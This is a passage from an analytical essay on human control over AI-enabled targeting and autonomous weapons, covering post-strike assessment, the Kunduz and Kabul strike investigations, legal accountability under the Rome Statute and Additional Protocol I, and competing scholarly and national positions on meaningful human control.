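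Software could therefore serve as one of the independent checks, particularly for tedious comparisons that a tired reviewer would skip, such as comparing a proposed target with public maps, as some targeting specialists want. For this to work, the checking program has to use evidence that the program proposing the target did not. Two copies of the same language model reading the same intelligence reports would probably miss many of the same things.

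## Assessment, investigation and responsibility after a strike

Planting bad targets in exercises can reveal errors that all of a force's reviewers share. Checking what real strikes did can also reveal them. This checking happens in phase 6, combat assessment. Its best-known part is battle damage assessment, an estimate of what happened to the target. Staff also judge whether the weapon worked as expected and whether to strike again.

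### What staff can see after a strike

In American doctrine, analysts assess damage in three steps. They start with physical damage, such as a hole in the roof of an ammunition depot, which a drone may show within minutes. They then estimate functional damage, which here is whether the enemy can still store and issue shells at the depot. Finally, they assess the effect on the whole supply system. If the enemy sends its shells through other depots, the strike may have changed nothing at the front, but analysts could need weeks to find that out.

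Analysts often get little further than the first step, assessing physical damage. Ekelhof gives the example of bombing an airfield as part of a campaign to make a regime look unable to protect its people. Analysts can count the wrecked aircraft, but they can't measure a change in public attitudes until it affects behaviour, and even then only with great difficulty. Nor can they tell from physical damage alone whether the target was the right one, since the bombs that struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade would have rated well on that measure.

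Harm to civilians is even harder to see. Ekelhof notes that it is not always apparent in an air campaign, and that a force may need people on the ground to judge whether a strike was lawful. A collapsed roof hides anyone beneath it, and neighbours may have taken the wounded away before the next drone passes. A force with no troops nearby depends on residents, journalists and aid groups to tell it what happened.

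The commander can use the results to adjust the objectives in phase 1, but sometimes the target lists need correcting too. If the depot turns out to have been a grain store, staff need to recheck every building that analysts identified in the same way. Where control is distributed, errors go uncorrected without this step, because the analyst, the lawyer and the aircrew all hear that the strike destroyed its target and have no reason to do anything differently.

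Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and 50 of them hit civilians by mistake. If staff looking from the air notice one mistake in ten, the records show five, an error rate of 0.5 percent. A commander who would halt the campaign at an error rate of 1 percent therefore continues it, even though the true rate is 5 percent. The other 45 strikes are recorded as successes, and if engineers use those records to train the next version of the targeting software, they will train it to repeat errors such as identifying a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher.

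An audit of American practice found this kind of weakness in phase 6. In 2021 the inspector general of the Department of Defense (DoD) concluded that US Central Command had followed doctrine and its own procedures before strikes, but had documented civilian casualties inconsistently afterwards. As a result, according to a later report by the DoD Inspector General (2026), the command could not show that its subordinates had followed policy, or develop and apply the right lessons. An independent assessment, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, observes that people sometimes treat accounting for harm as secondary to preventing it, although the accounting is how a force learns to prevent it.

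### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. MSF counted 42 dead. The crew believed they were attacking a government intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had occupied, which was several hundred metres away.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, presented the main findings of the military's investigation that November. Central Command published a redacted version the following April.

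The first failure came before take-off, when the crew left 69 minutes early without the usual briefing or the no-strike data, which would have shown them the hospital. They left early because they thought troops were under fire. In flight, the aircraft lost its ability to send video and electronic messages. The crew then moved several miles away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and at that distance their targeting system was less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the headquarters, the system pointed to an open field. They looked nearby for a large building that matched the description from the ground, and found the hospital.

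The crew had evidence that they were wrong. Once the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. They also saw no hostile activity at the hospital. The special forces commander on the ground, who wanted the strike, relied on what Afghan troops said and could not adequately tell the two buildings apart. A minute before firing, the crew gave headquarters the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters staff had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

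The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m., and MSF telephoned the military at 2:20. Headquarters and the ground commander did not realise what was happening until 2:37, by which time the crew had stopped firing. The military had received the correct information with more than half of the attack still to come, but it did not reach the crew.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced a criminal trial. General Joseph Votel, then the head of Central Command, said that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But he denied that this was a war crime, saying that none of them knew they were striking a hospital and that the term is typically reserved for intentional acts. The United States made condolence payments to victims and their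 families. MSF asked for an independent international investigation, which never took place.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a residential courtyard. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

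This was a dynamic strike, and the main error was in identifying the target. Analysts had an intelligence warning of another attack involving a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. They followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and interpreted each thing they saw as fitting the warning, and mistook containers of water for explosives. Longer observation does little to correct this kind of error if all the observers start from the same belief.

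Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented the results of an investigation in November 2021. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before launch, although Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. CNN reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had warned of civilians there, but only seconds before the missile hit.

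In phase 6, analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and assessed within three hours that at least three children had been killed, according to military documents that The New York Times later obtained through a lawsuit. But three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly called it "righteous". Officials cited a second explosion as proof that the car had carried a bomb, though investigators later thought a propane tank was a more likely cause. Central Command admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published its own reconstruction of Ahmadi's day.

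Said found no violation of the law and left discipline to the commanders. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of two senior commanders to punish nobody. Said had instead recommended changes to the process, such as adding people to the strike cell to challenge the identification, improving the flow of information and reviewing how the cell checks for civilians. These were sensible responses to the errors Said found, but treating a disaster purely as a failure of process leaves no individual accountable for it.

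### Too many people to blame, or nobody

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued that each official should answer for their own contribution, taking into account what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise. He rejected both placing all the blame on the person at the top and dividing it equally among everyone involved. At Kunduz, his approach would mean separately assessing the responsibility of the officer who let the aircraft leave without the no-strike data, the crew who discounted the coordinates and the staff who did not check them.

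The responsibility gap is a different problem, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. People usually hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible for what it does because the operator or manufacturer can predict and control it. If the machine learns and changes in use, there may be nobody who can. In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied this problem to weapons. Sparrow considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, concluded that none of them could fairly be blamed for an autonomous weapon's crimes, and argued that using such weapons would therefore be wrong.

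A commander who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour breaks Roorda's rule about holding back when in doubt. The commander can be blamed for that, so the responsibility gap is narrower than Sparrow suggests. The gap remains when a weapon passes careful tests and then does something nobody had good reason to expect. In a network, the problem of many hands can be the larger difficulty, because each person may have had good reason to expect somebody else to catch the error.

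Criminal law makes both problems worse. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime if it is intentional, and a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that it will cause clearly excessive harm. In the hypothetical networked strike, only the analyst knew that the vehicle was harmless, and only the launch crew could still abort. A criminal court judges each person on what that person knew and did, so it cannot add the analyst's knowledge to the crew's failure to abort. Each further division of the work makes it more likely that knowledge and the ability to abort will be split between different people.

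Some courts accept a lower standard of fault. In the Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attacker who recklessly disregards the risk to civilians can also be guilty, and the UN mission that examined the school strike at Minab also relied on recklessness. But it is hard to call someone reckless about a risk that three other departments have certified as low.

Command responsibility is meant to reach the people above. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes on three conditions:

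1. the subordinates were under the commander's effective command and control;
2. the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes;
3. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains an earlier version of this rule in Articles 86 and 87. The United States has ratified neither treaty, although it accepts command responsibility as a principle. The doctrine has a serious limit here, because it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, so if knowledge was so scattered that no subordinate committed one, the commander is not liable under this rule.

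Defenders of distributed control can reply that criminal guilt is only one form of responsibility. Under Article 91 of the same protocol, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case calls for it, even if no guilty individual has been identified. Commanders also keep their duties to take precautions and supervise their forces, however many people help them. American military law punishes dereliction of duty even when it is only negligent, so Kunduz could have led to courts martial without proof of intent. The military chose to issue reprimands as a matter of discipline, and the law did not require that choice.

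This reply shows that spreading control does not abolish responsibility, but it is less convincing about what victims can expect. Few courts can hear a claim against a foreign state for its conduct in war, and states often pay condolence money without accepting liability. The same armed force usually investigates, decides what to publish and chooses the punishment. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still demanding the findings on the Minab school strike in July 2026.

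Assessment also affects what commanders can be guilty of. A commander who learns that the network has hit three lorries and sends it out again unchanged can no longer claim ignorance, and may be personally reckless. If nobody assesses the strikes, the commander never learns this. The "should have known" standard is meant to stop commanders from benefiting from their own neglect, but a prosecutor would still have to show what a proper assessment would have found.

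### Records of a networked strike

An investigator can reconstruct an ordinary strike partly by interviewing people. In the invented network, much of what happened at 03:10 took place between programs and nobody saw it, so the force would have to decide beforehand which records to keep.

| What the investigator needs to find out | What the force has to keep |
|---|---|
| What the drone detected | The original images, timed by a clock that all parts of the network share |
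| Why the software labelled the vehicle a launcher | The exact software version, its inputs, the score of 0.93 and the other possible targets |
| Who set the conditions for firing | The names and dates behind the 0.90 threshold, the 30-second veto and the rule that silence means consent |
| What each person knew | A copy of each person's screen, and the messages they received and opened |
| Who could still stop it | Gaps in tracking, the state of each link and any attempt to abort |
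| What it hit | The seeker's last images and every later report of harm at that place |

The force also needs to keep each version of the software it used. If engineers replace the classifier every week and delete the old version, nobody can rerun it to see whether it repeats the mistake on the same image or how many other vehicles it would have mislabelled. A language model may give a different answer each time, so the force would also need to keep its original output.

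Records of cancelled strikes also matter because they show how often the watch officer used the veto. Somebody outside the unit should hold all these files, because the people with the best access to them may also have the most to lose. Even a complete log would show what was on the officer's screen but not whether the officer was looking at it.

None of this helps unless staff can match a report from outside to the right file. A villager may know only that something destroyed a lorry near the river at about three in the morning, so staff need to be able to search by place and time across every command that might have fired.

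### The American offices after 2025

The United States had been building a system to investigate civilian harm and learn from it. In 2022, after what Just Security calls damning media reports about botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which had 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. ProPublica describes a process in which reports of harm would lead to an assessment or investigation, and the lessons would go into training. The plan also created a common database for incidents of harm and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon must operate by law.

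By February 2025 the Pentagon had made progress on all 11 of the plan's objectives, according to the DoD Inspector General, although slow hiring and poor oversight had delayed the plan. Early that year Hegseth asked the military's top commanders about cutting the programme. None of them chose to abolish it, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine preferred to keep it with 65 percent fewer staff, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's civilian leadership disagreed and called the programme redundant.

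Ismay and Khan, in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*, reported in March 2025 that staff at the policy office and the Center had heard that both would close. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law behind the Center. By June the Army had folded the Center into other policy offices. One official quoted in Military.com's *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) called this "strategic sidelining". The Center survived, but its staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by that September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). ProPublica reports that the number of civilian protection staff across the whole military fell from a little under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command went from 16 people, or ten by its commander's account, to one.

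The planned database for recording what happened to civilians also lost its funding. Work on it was due to start on 1 October 2025, and it would have served three of the Center's nine legal purposes. The Center had already used artificial intelligence to speed up work that comes before a strike. It added information about civilians to Maven's maps and built an assistant to help staff validate such information. In one exercise, the assistant cut the time staff needed for validation by 97 percent, but the published result does not cover accuracy.

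In May 2026 the inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with its civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy disagreed that the Pentagon needed a plan to ensure compliance, arguing that the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general listed the dispute as unresolved.

By then, the war with Iran had tested the civilian protection staff who remained. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that month that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. If only one munition in a hundred had led to a credible report of harm, there would be about 136 cases, and one person spending a week on each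 would need more than two and a half years.

The Pentagon still counts some civilian casualties. It acknowledged 153 civilian deaths for 2025, all from its campaign in Yemen and most from two strikes, and counted 243 wounded there. Airwars recorded at least 224 reported deaths in Yemen, according to The Intercept. A study the Center commissioned suggests that in a large war, staff may have to estimate harm across a whole campaign rather than incident by incident. Such totals could warn a commander of a problem, but they would not show which label, threshold or officer was behind a particular death, so they cannot replace investigations where responsibility is in question.

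Part of the programme may return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff, rebuilding the teams at the regional commands and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. ProPublica reports that the commanders supported this. In August JINSA, a Washington think tank, listed a provision on civilian harm investigations among the proposals for the 2027 defence bill (JINSA, 2026). But the United States sent no delegation in September when a multinational group on protecting civilians that it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

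## The objection that spread control leaves single attacks unlimited

Critics of distributed control think it lets a force attack targets that nobody has to look at first. Investigating past strikes may help the force do better next time, but it doesn't help the people near the next target if nobody has to look at that target before the attack. Suppose a commander sends a group of loitering weapons over a province for a week to destroy any rocket launcher they find. Ministers have approved launchers as a target set, engineers have tested the software, lawyers have reviewed the weapon, analysts have studied how the enemy uses launchers, and staff have drawn the boundary. During the week the weapons strike 60 vehicles, and no person sees any of them beforehand.

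If human decisions at earlier stages are enough for human control, this operation is under human control, and so is almost every other use of a weapon, because somebody bought it, set it up and launched it. Defenders can tighten the standard by asking what the planners knew, which rules out using a weapon among civilians when nobody knows how often it will mistake them for targets. But if the planners know the error rate and consider it acceptable, the account does not limit how long the weapons may fly or how many vehicles they may hit on one person's approval.

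### How much violence counts as one attack

This objection can be put in legal terms using Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from attacking if they expect the harm to be excessive. They owe these duties for each attack, so the amount of judgement the law requires depends on how much violence a single attack contains. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and sets no limit on their size.

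If each of the 60 strikes is an attack, someone must verify the target and judge proportionality 60 times, but if the whole week is one attack, the commander can do both just once, on the first morning.

Judging the strikes together can also change whether they count as proportionate. Suppose staff expect the operation to destroy 60 launchers and kill 45 civilians, and the commander judges this proportionate. One strike then hits an empty launcher beside a clinic and kills 20 people. Hardly anyone would defend that strike by itself, but it is only one-sixtieth of a week-long attack that was judged proportionate. The duty to call off an unlawful attack would formally last all seven days, but it applies when the problem becomes apparent, and people who aren't monitoring the individual strikes won't notice one.

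Some states measure military advantage over more than one strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, lists eleven states, including the United States, Britain and France, that consider the advantage of an attack "as a whole". This is reasonable because destroying one radar may achieve little while the rest of an air defence system works, so a commander who attacks the system has to count the radars together.

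The ICRC accepts that reasoning but adds two limits. The whole must be a finite event, and the strikes must be related, for instance by all serving to destroy one composite objective. A week is finite too, so the first limit restricts little by itself. The second restricts more, since the 60 launchers may have nothing in common except their type and province. Unless the commander can show that they belong together, perhaps as one brigade preparing one barrage, each strike's own military advantage has to justify the civilian harm it causes. Even related strikes share only the military advantage, so somebody still has to check each target.

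The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as one attack, even if several munitions hit the target at once. It holds that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which humans can make the legal judgements. It also cites a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

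This definition stops a commander from treating a week of strikes as one attack, but it doesn't require anyone to control the weapon at the time of each strike. All 60 attacks begin on the first morning, and the last may end seven days later. In this respect the ICRC, like Roorda, relies on control before launch. It limits attacks because the commander would have to foresee every object that might trigger a strike anywhere in the province, and everyone near it, for a week. Nobody could do that, so the commander would have to shrink the area, shorten the search or choose another weapon.

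### What the critics would require

Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks partly to prevent such open-ended operations. Heather Roff, who later developed the idea with the organisation's head, Richard Moyes, explains the choice in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Moyes focused on individual attacks to confine weapons in time and space, for example with a geographical boundary in their software, so that users could anticipate the effects. He also thought it would be hard to program a list of permissible targets in advance, because whether an object is a lawful target depends on context. Control over an attack would include adequate information about that context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who planned and carried out the attack.

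Roff reports that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept" designed to get states to negotiate. This helps explain why Article 36's early papers left so much open. The phrase can still describe a sensible limit, but it doesn't specify how large an attack a commander may launch.

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict. It would permit others only with limits on the area, duration and number of engagements, and only where no civilians are present. It also says a person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible.

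The ICRC would also restrict these weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It asked negotiators in August to restore this restriction, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A tank remains a military object wherever it goes, but a lorry that soldiers have borrowed is one only while they use it, and a weapon that recognises the lorry by its shape can't detect whether they are still using it.

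In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a more flexible scheme. They object that the Dutch "wider loop" leaves a state with a duty of care towards civilians but no means of fulfilling it once the weapon is in flight. They also reject a uniform ban on weapons selecting targets, because it would outlaw missile shields that few people oppose.

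In their view, human control should catch errors before they kill civilians, ensure that someone can be held responsible, and leave decisions about human life to a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. They use five levels of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini set out in *Filling the Empty Box*, adapting a scale by Noel Sharkey.

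| Level | Who does what | Where they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses one | Everywhere, as the default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose during planning, or attacks on people in places without civilians |
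| 4 | A program selects and engages, and a person can override it | Purely defensive systems that fire at objects such as incoming rockets |
| 5 | A program selects and engages with no further human involvement | Not acceptable, unless very tight limits on space and time make the choice traceable to a person |

States would have to agree on any use of levels 3 and 4. Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, move the requirement back towards levels 1 and 2.

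In one of Amoroso and Tamburrini's borderline cases, a crew fires a salvo at a particular line of enemy tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same one. Each missile picks its own tank, but Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the targets as the humans' choice because people picked the line. In another case, the operator of a British Brimstone missile marks a "kill box", and the missile searches inside it for a target. The missile can't loiter, so the operator must already believe that the box contains valid targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini still find a missing link, because the missile rather than the operator chooses the target.

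According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early Brimstone that worked only autonomously was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select the target with a laser. This shows that one air force wanted a person to choose the target in a campaign fought among civilians, but not that a kill box would be unacceptable around an armoured column in an empty desert.

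### Whether the last person would really judge

All these proposals assume that a person close to the strike would add judgement. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that such a person could often do so, and describes three obstacles in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*.

One obstacle is cognitive. People who work with fast computer systems tend to reason quickly and automatically, building a coherent story from fragments and overlooking missing evidence. Another is epistemic, since the software may sort the world by features its user would never consider. Schwarz gives the example of a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by whether there was snow in the background. An operator who sees only the label "wolf" has no reason to ask about the snow. The last obstacle is time,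 because the machine may finish before a person understands what it is doing.

Schwarz also argues that people find it harder to feel the weight of a decision to kill when it is spread over many interfaces and components. This counts against distributed control. An analyst who confirms a label, a lawyer who reviews a summary and an officer who lets a timer run out may each believe that somebody else decided.

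But the three obstacles affect the last operator at least as much as a planner, who usually has more time. Schwarz's argument is therefore a reason to reject any arrangement that deprives people of time and evidence, at whatever stage, and doesn't support simply moving the judgement to the final seconds. Schwarz accepts that meaningful human control is useful as a legal minimum, but concludes that nobody can secure the conditions for moral agency with these weapons. That conclusion probably overstates the psychology. In the aircraft identification experiment, most of the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice from an AI when they could see enough to check it.

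Ingvild Bode, who studies how military practice shapes international norms, has a different worry, that the standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that the accepted quality of human control depends partly on how states design and use their systems, whatever they declare in Geneva. About 89 states operate air defence systems. Since the 1960s, designers have gradually turned the operators of many such systems from active controllers into supervisors, who may have only a couple of seconds to authorise or stop a shot.

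The anti-personnel loitering munitions that Bode examined can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A 5-kilometre range covers about 79 square kilometres around the launcher, and a 50-kilometre range covers about 7,850. Most manufacturers say a human is in or on the loop, but many of these weapons seem able to attack without one. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having both autonomous and manual modes. After a UN panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it autonomously, STM said that an operator fully performed the weapon's missions.

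Bode concludes that decades of practice, rather than deliberate choice, have led states to treat a reduced form of control as appropriate. This poses a problem for the argument from the F-16, which uses a routine strike as a benchmark for new weapons. If the benchmark is whatever armed forces already do, each new practice can justify the next.

The evidence for this drift is limited to open sources, including manufacturers' own descriptions, and the fact that a weapon could attack unaided doesn't prove that anyone uses it that way. States may also tolerate a practice without thinking it adequate. With the modified Brimstone, practice moved the other way, towards more human choice.

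### The case for control set before launch

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the critics look for human control at the wrong stage. Wood (2026) borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. Wood argues that people need not take part in the firing loop as long as they control the policy loop and understand the weapon.

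Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The commander can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Staff can require several sensors to agree before it strikes, and load a list of markings it must avoid. The commander has then decided a great deal about what the weapon will hit, although nobody watches it. Wood adds that if control had to be continuous, a soldier who lays an anti-tank mine or fires long-range artillery would lack it too.

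Wood also thinks the "individual attacks" standard would forbid too much, and calls demands of this kind a disguised ban. The standard would forbid missile defenses that fire faster than a person can react. And if every warhead counts as an attack, a gunner who fires a shell that scatters several warheads has launched several attacks without being able to foresee the exact conditions of any of them.

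Schwarz and Wood both start from the view of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that responsible agents have "guidance control" over their actions. This means, roughly, that the process leading to an action responds to reasons and is the agent's own. Wood thinks someone who sets a thermostat meets this standard, even though the thermostat adjusts the temperature. Schwarz thinks that when an opaque system steers an operator, the decision may not be the operator's own.

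They are closer on software that recommends targets. Wood worries that an officer who defers to such software has handed over the judgement, even if the officer approves every strike, whereas a commander who plans an autonomous attack carefully has had to think it through. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name could therefore have less control than a commander whose weapon nobody supervises. This is a fair warning against measuring control by counting approvals, but it compares a careless officer with a careful commander.

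Another of Wood's examples shows how little this notion of control excludes. According to Wood, someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the weapon but exercises it with gross negligence. That is coherent, but it concedes most of what the critics claim, because if blind firing counts as meaningful control, nearly all the limits on force must come from the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The ICRC, by contrast, describes the use of a weapon whose effects the user can't predict as "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore indiscriminate.

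Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and says that responsible use needs narrow limits on place and time. Wood also assumes that the people involved act in good faith, which is reasonable when defining control. But a rule also has to restrain a commander who is under pressure to let the weapons fly for another day.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a stricter definition, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order that meets two conditions:

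- if the commander gives it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

To claim this kind of control, the commander must be confident that the battlefield resembles the one the plan assumed. That confidence fades as vehicles and people move. Wood's anti-tank weapon may satisfy the definition for one quiet night on a familiar stretch of front, but it is unlikely to do so for a week across a province.

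Roff answers the objection without choosing between the whole process and the single attack. Roff insists that meaningful human control was always about processes and rules, and that no one has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after releasing it. In the 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Moyes placed control at three nested levels: before, during and after a war. But Roff also regards the individual attack as the right unit for applying the law. On this account, rules and training from before a war shape each attack, but neither they nor a later investigation can replace control during the attack.

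This is compatible with Ekelhof's view that meaningful human control could still serve as a threshold if it reflects how armed forces divide their decisions. Neither Roff nor Ekelhof defines the threshold precisely enough to decide a hard case.

### A combined test

One way to specify it is to require control at both ends. An attack would count as under human control only if it met three conditions:

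1. People have approved and checked the target, or the class of target, and know how the weapon behaves in the conditions it will meet.
2. A named person has current information about what the weapon will hit and who is near it.
3. That person can refuse the strike, and the strike does not go ahead if they refuse or do not answer.

"Attack" here has roughly the ICRC's meaning, one selection of one object. However, a group of objects that a person has picked out together, such as the line of tanks, counts as one object. The information must include more than the targeting software's label, since someone who sees only that label has no independent reason to refuse.

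There are two ways to meet the second condition. The named person may know the particular object, or may know everything in the area that could trigger the weapon or be hurt by it. The second route is what stops the test from becoming a ban in disguise, but such knowledge can expire quickly. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive on a road at random, two an hour on average. The chance that none has arrived *t* hours after somebody last looked is:

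*Chance that the road is still clear = e^(−2t)*

The chance is 95 percent after about a minute and a half. It falls to 37 percent after half an hour and to less than 2 percent after two hours. On a remote track with one civilian vehicle a day, it stays above 95 percent for about 74 minutes. No single time limit would suit both places, but in each a force can estimate how long a commander's information will stay reliable.

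The F-16 strike meets the first condition, because staff chose and checked that particular compound. The pilot can refuse by not pressing the release switch, but sees only cloud and so has no current information about who is inside. The strike passes if a named officer at headquarters looks at a recent source shortly before release, can reach the pilot by radio, and must confirm before the bomb falls. It fails if the last look was the day before and nobody is assigned to look again. Existing practice therefore doesn't automatically pass the test, which answers part of Bode's concern.

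An area-search munition fails the test if it searches a valley with farm traffic for two hours and strikes without sending back a picture. However careful the planning was, after a few minutes nobody knows what is in the valley. The munition can pass if it sends back a clear image and waits for approval, but then it is no longer autonomous, because a person intervenes after activation.

It can also pass without a link. Suppose a drone has just shown an officer three launchers in a quarry and nothing else. Friendly troops have closed the only road in, and the munition will arrive within three minutes. The officer knows everything the munition could hit, though not which launcher it will hit, and can decline to launch. Brimstone's kill box would likewise pass or fail according to what the operator knows about the box.

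Weapons that home in on radars fall between these cases. The Israeli Harpy NG can search for up to nine hours. The radar's signal is largely enough to identify the object but gives no information about its surroundings, and Amoroso and Tamburrini note that an enemy can move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital. A long search could therefore be acceptable over an empty stretch of sea but not near a town. The week-long hunt for launchers would be unacceptable almost anywhere people live.

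Missile shields need an exception, because nobody can approve each shot in the few seconds available. This exception is easier to defend than most, because an incoming rocket carries no people and seldom resembles anything civilian, and a supervisor can turn the system off. But Bode's analysis draws on failures that include the downing of three civilian airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, so the exception should cover rockets, shells and missiles, but not aircraft with people aboard.

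The test would take less staff time than its opponents might fear. If an officer spends ten minutes on each of the 60 launchers, the week's work takes ten hours. At that rate, 1,000 strikes a day would need about 14 officers on 12-hour shifts, and more when many targets appear at once. Schwarz's doubts still apply to each officer, because signing an approval doesn't make someone think about it. Commanders would have to check that these officers sometimes refuse.

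Jamming is the more serious problem. When the link works, the test requires little more than the law does on the ICRC's reading. The ICRC holds that a weapon's speed doesn't excuse omitting a feasible precaution, and that commanders may have to choose a weapon that allows intervention over one that doesn't. When the enemy cuts the link, intervention may no longer be feasible, in which case the law requires less but the test still requires as much. The force would have to find a place it knows as well as it knows the quarry, send a crew, or let the launchers go, and the launchers it lets go may fire on its own towns.

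## How national policies and treaty drafts treat the idea

The United States, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands all treat control as something people exercise over much of a weapon's life. None applies a test as strict as the one above, which requires a named person who has current information and can refuse each strike. They differ in which stages they stress and in what, if anything, they would forbid.

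### Four national policies

American policy is based on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Designers must build weapons that let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the directive also covers design and development, because it requires realistic testing and legal reviews. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. The directive doesn't ban any category of autonomous weapon.

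Much depends on the meaning of "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that no single level of judgement suits every situation, and that the main issue was whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani give the example of a defensive counter-drone system in a high-threat area, which may need less live human input than a loitering munition over a city. This flexibility is sensible, but the armed force that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Mako and Al-Thani suggest minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions, because they fear the standard could otherwise become "more formal than substantive".

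In a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon refused additional contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to the human control that existing policy required.

In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described a "system of control" that runs from the legal framework, design and testing, through training and the rules for an operation, to the use of the weapon and the review afterwards. The paper was an early official statement of distributed control, but the system adds no prohibitions to existing law. Australia's delegate confirmed this in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. The delegate said that control and human judgement are a means of complying with the law of armed conflict,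 not a separate legal duty. Australia would not accept wording that required particular control measures in all circumstances.

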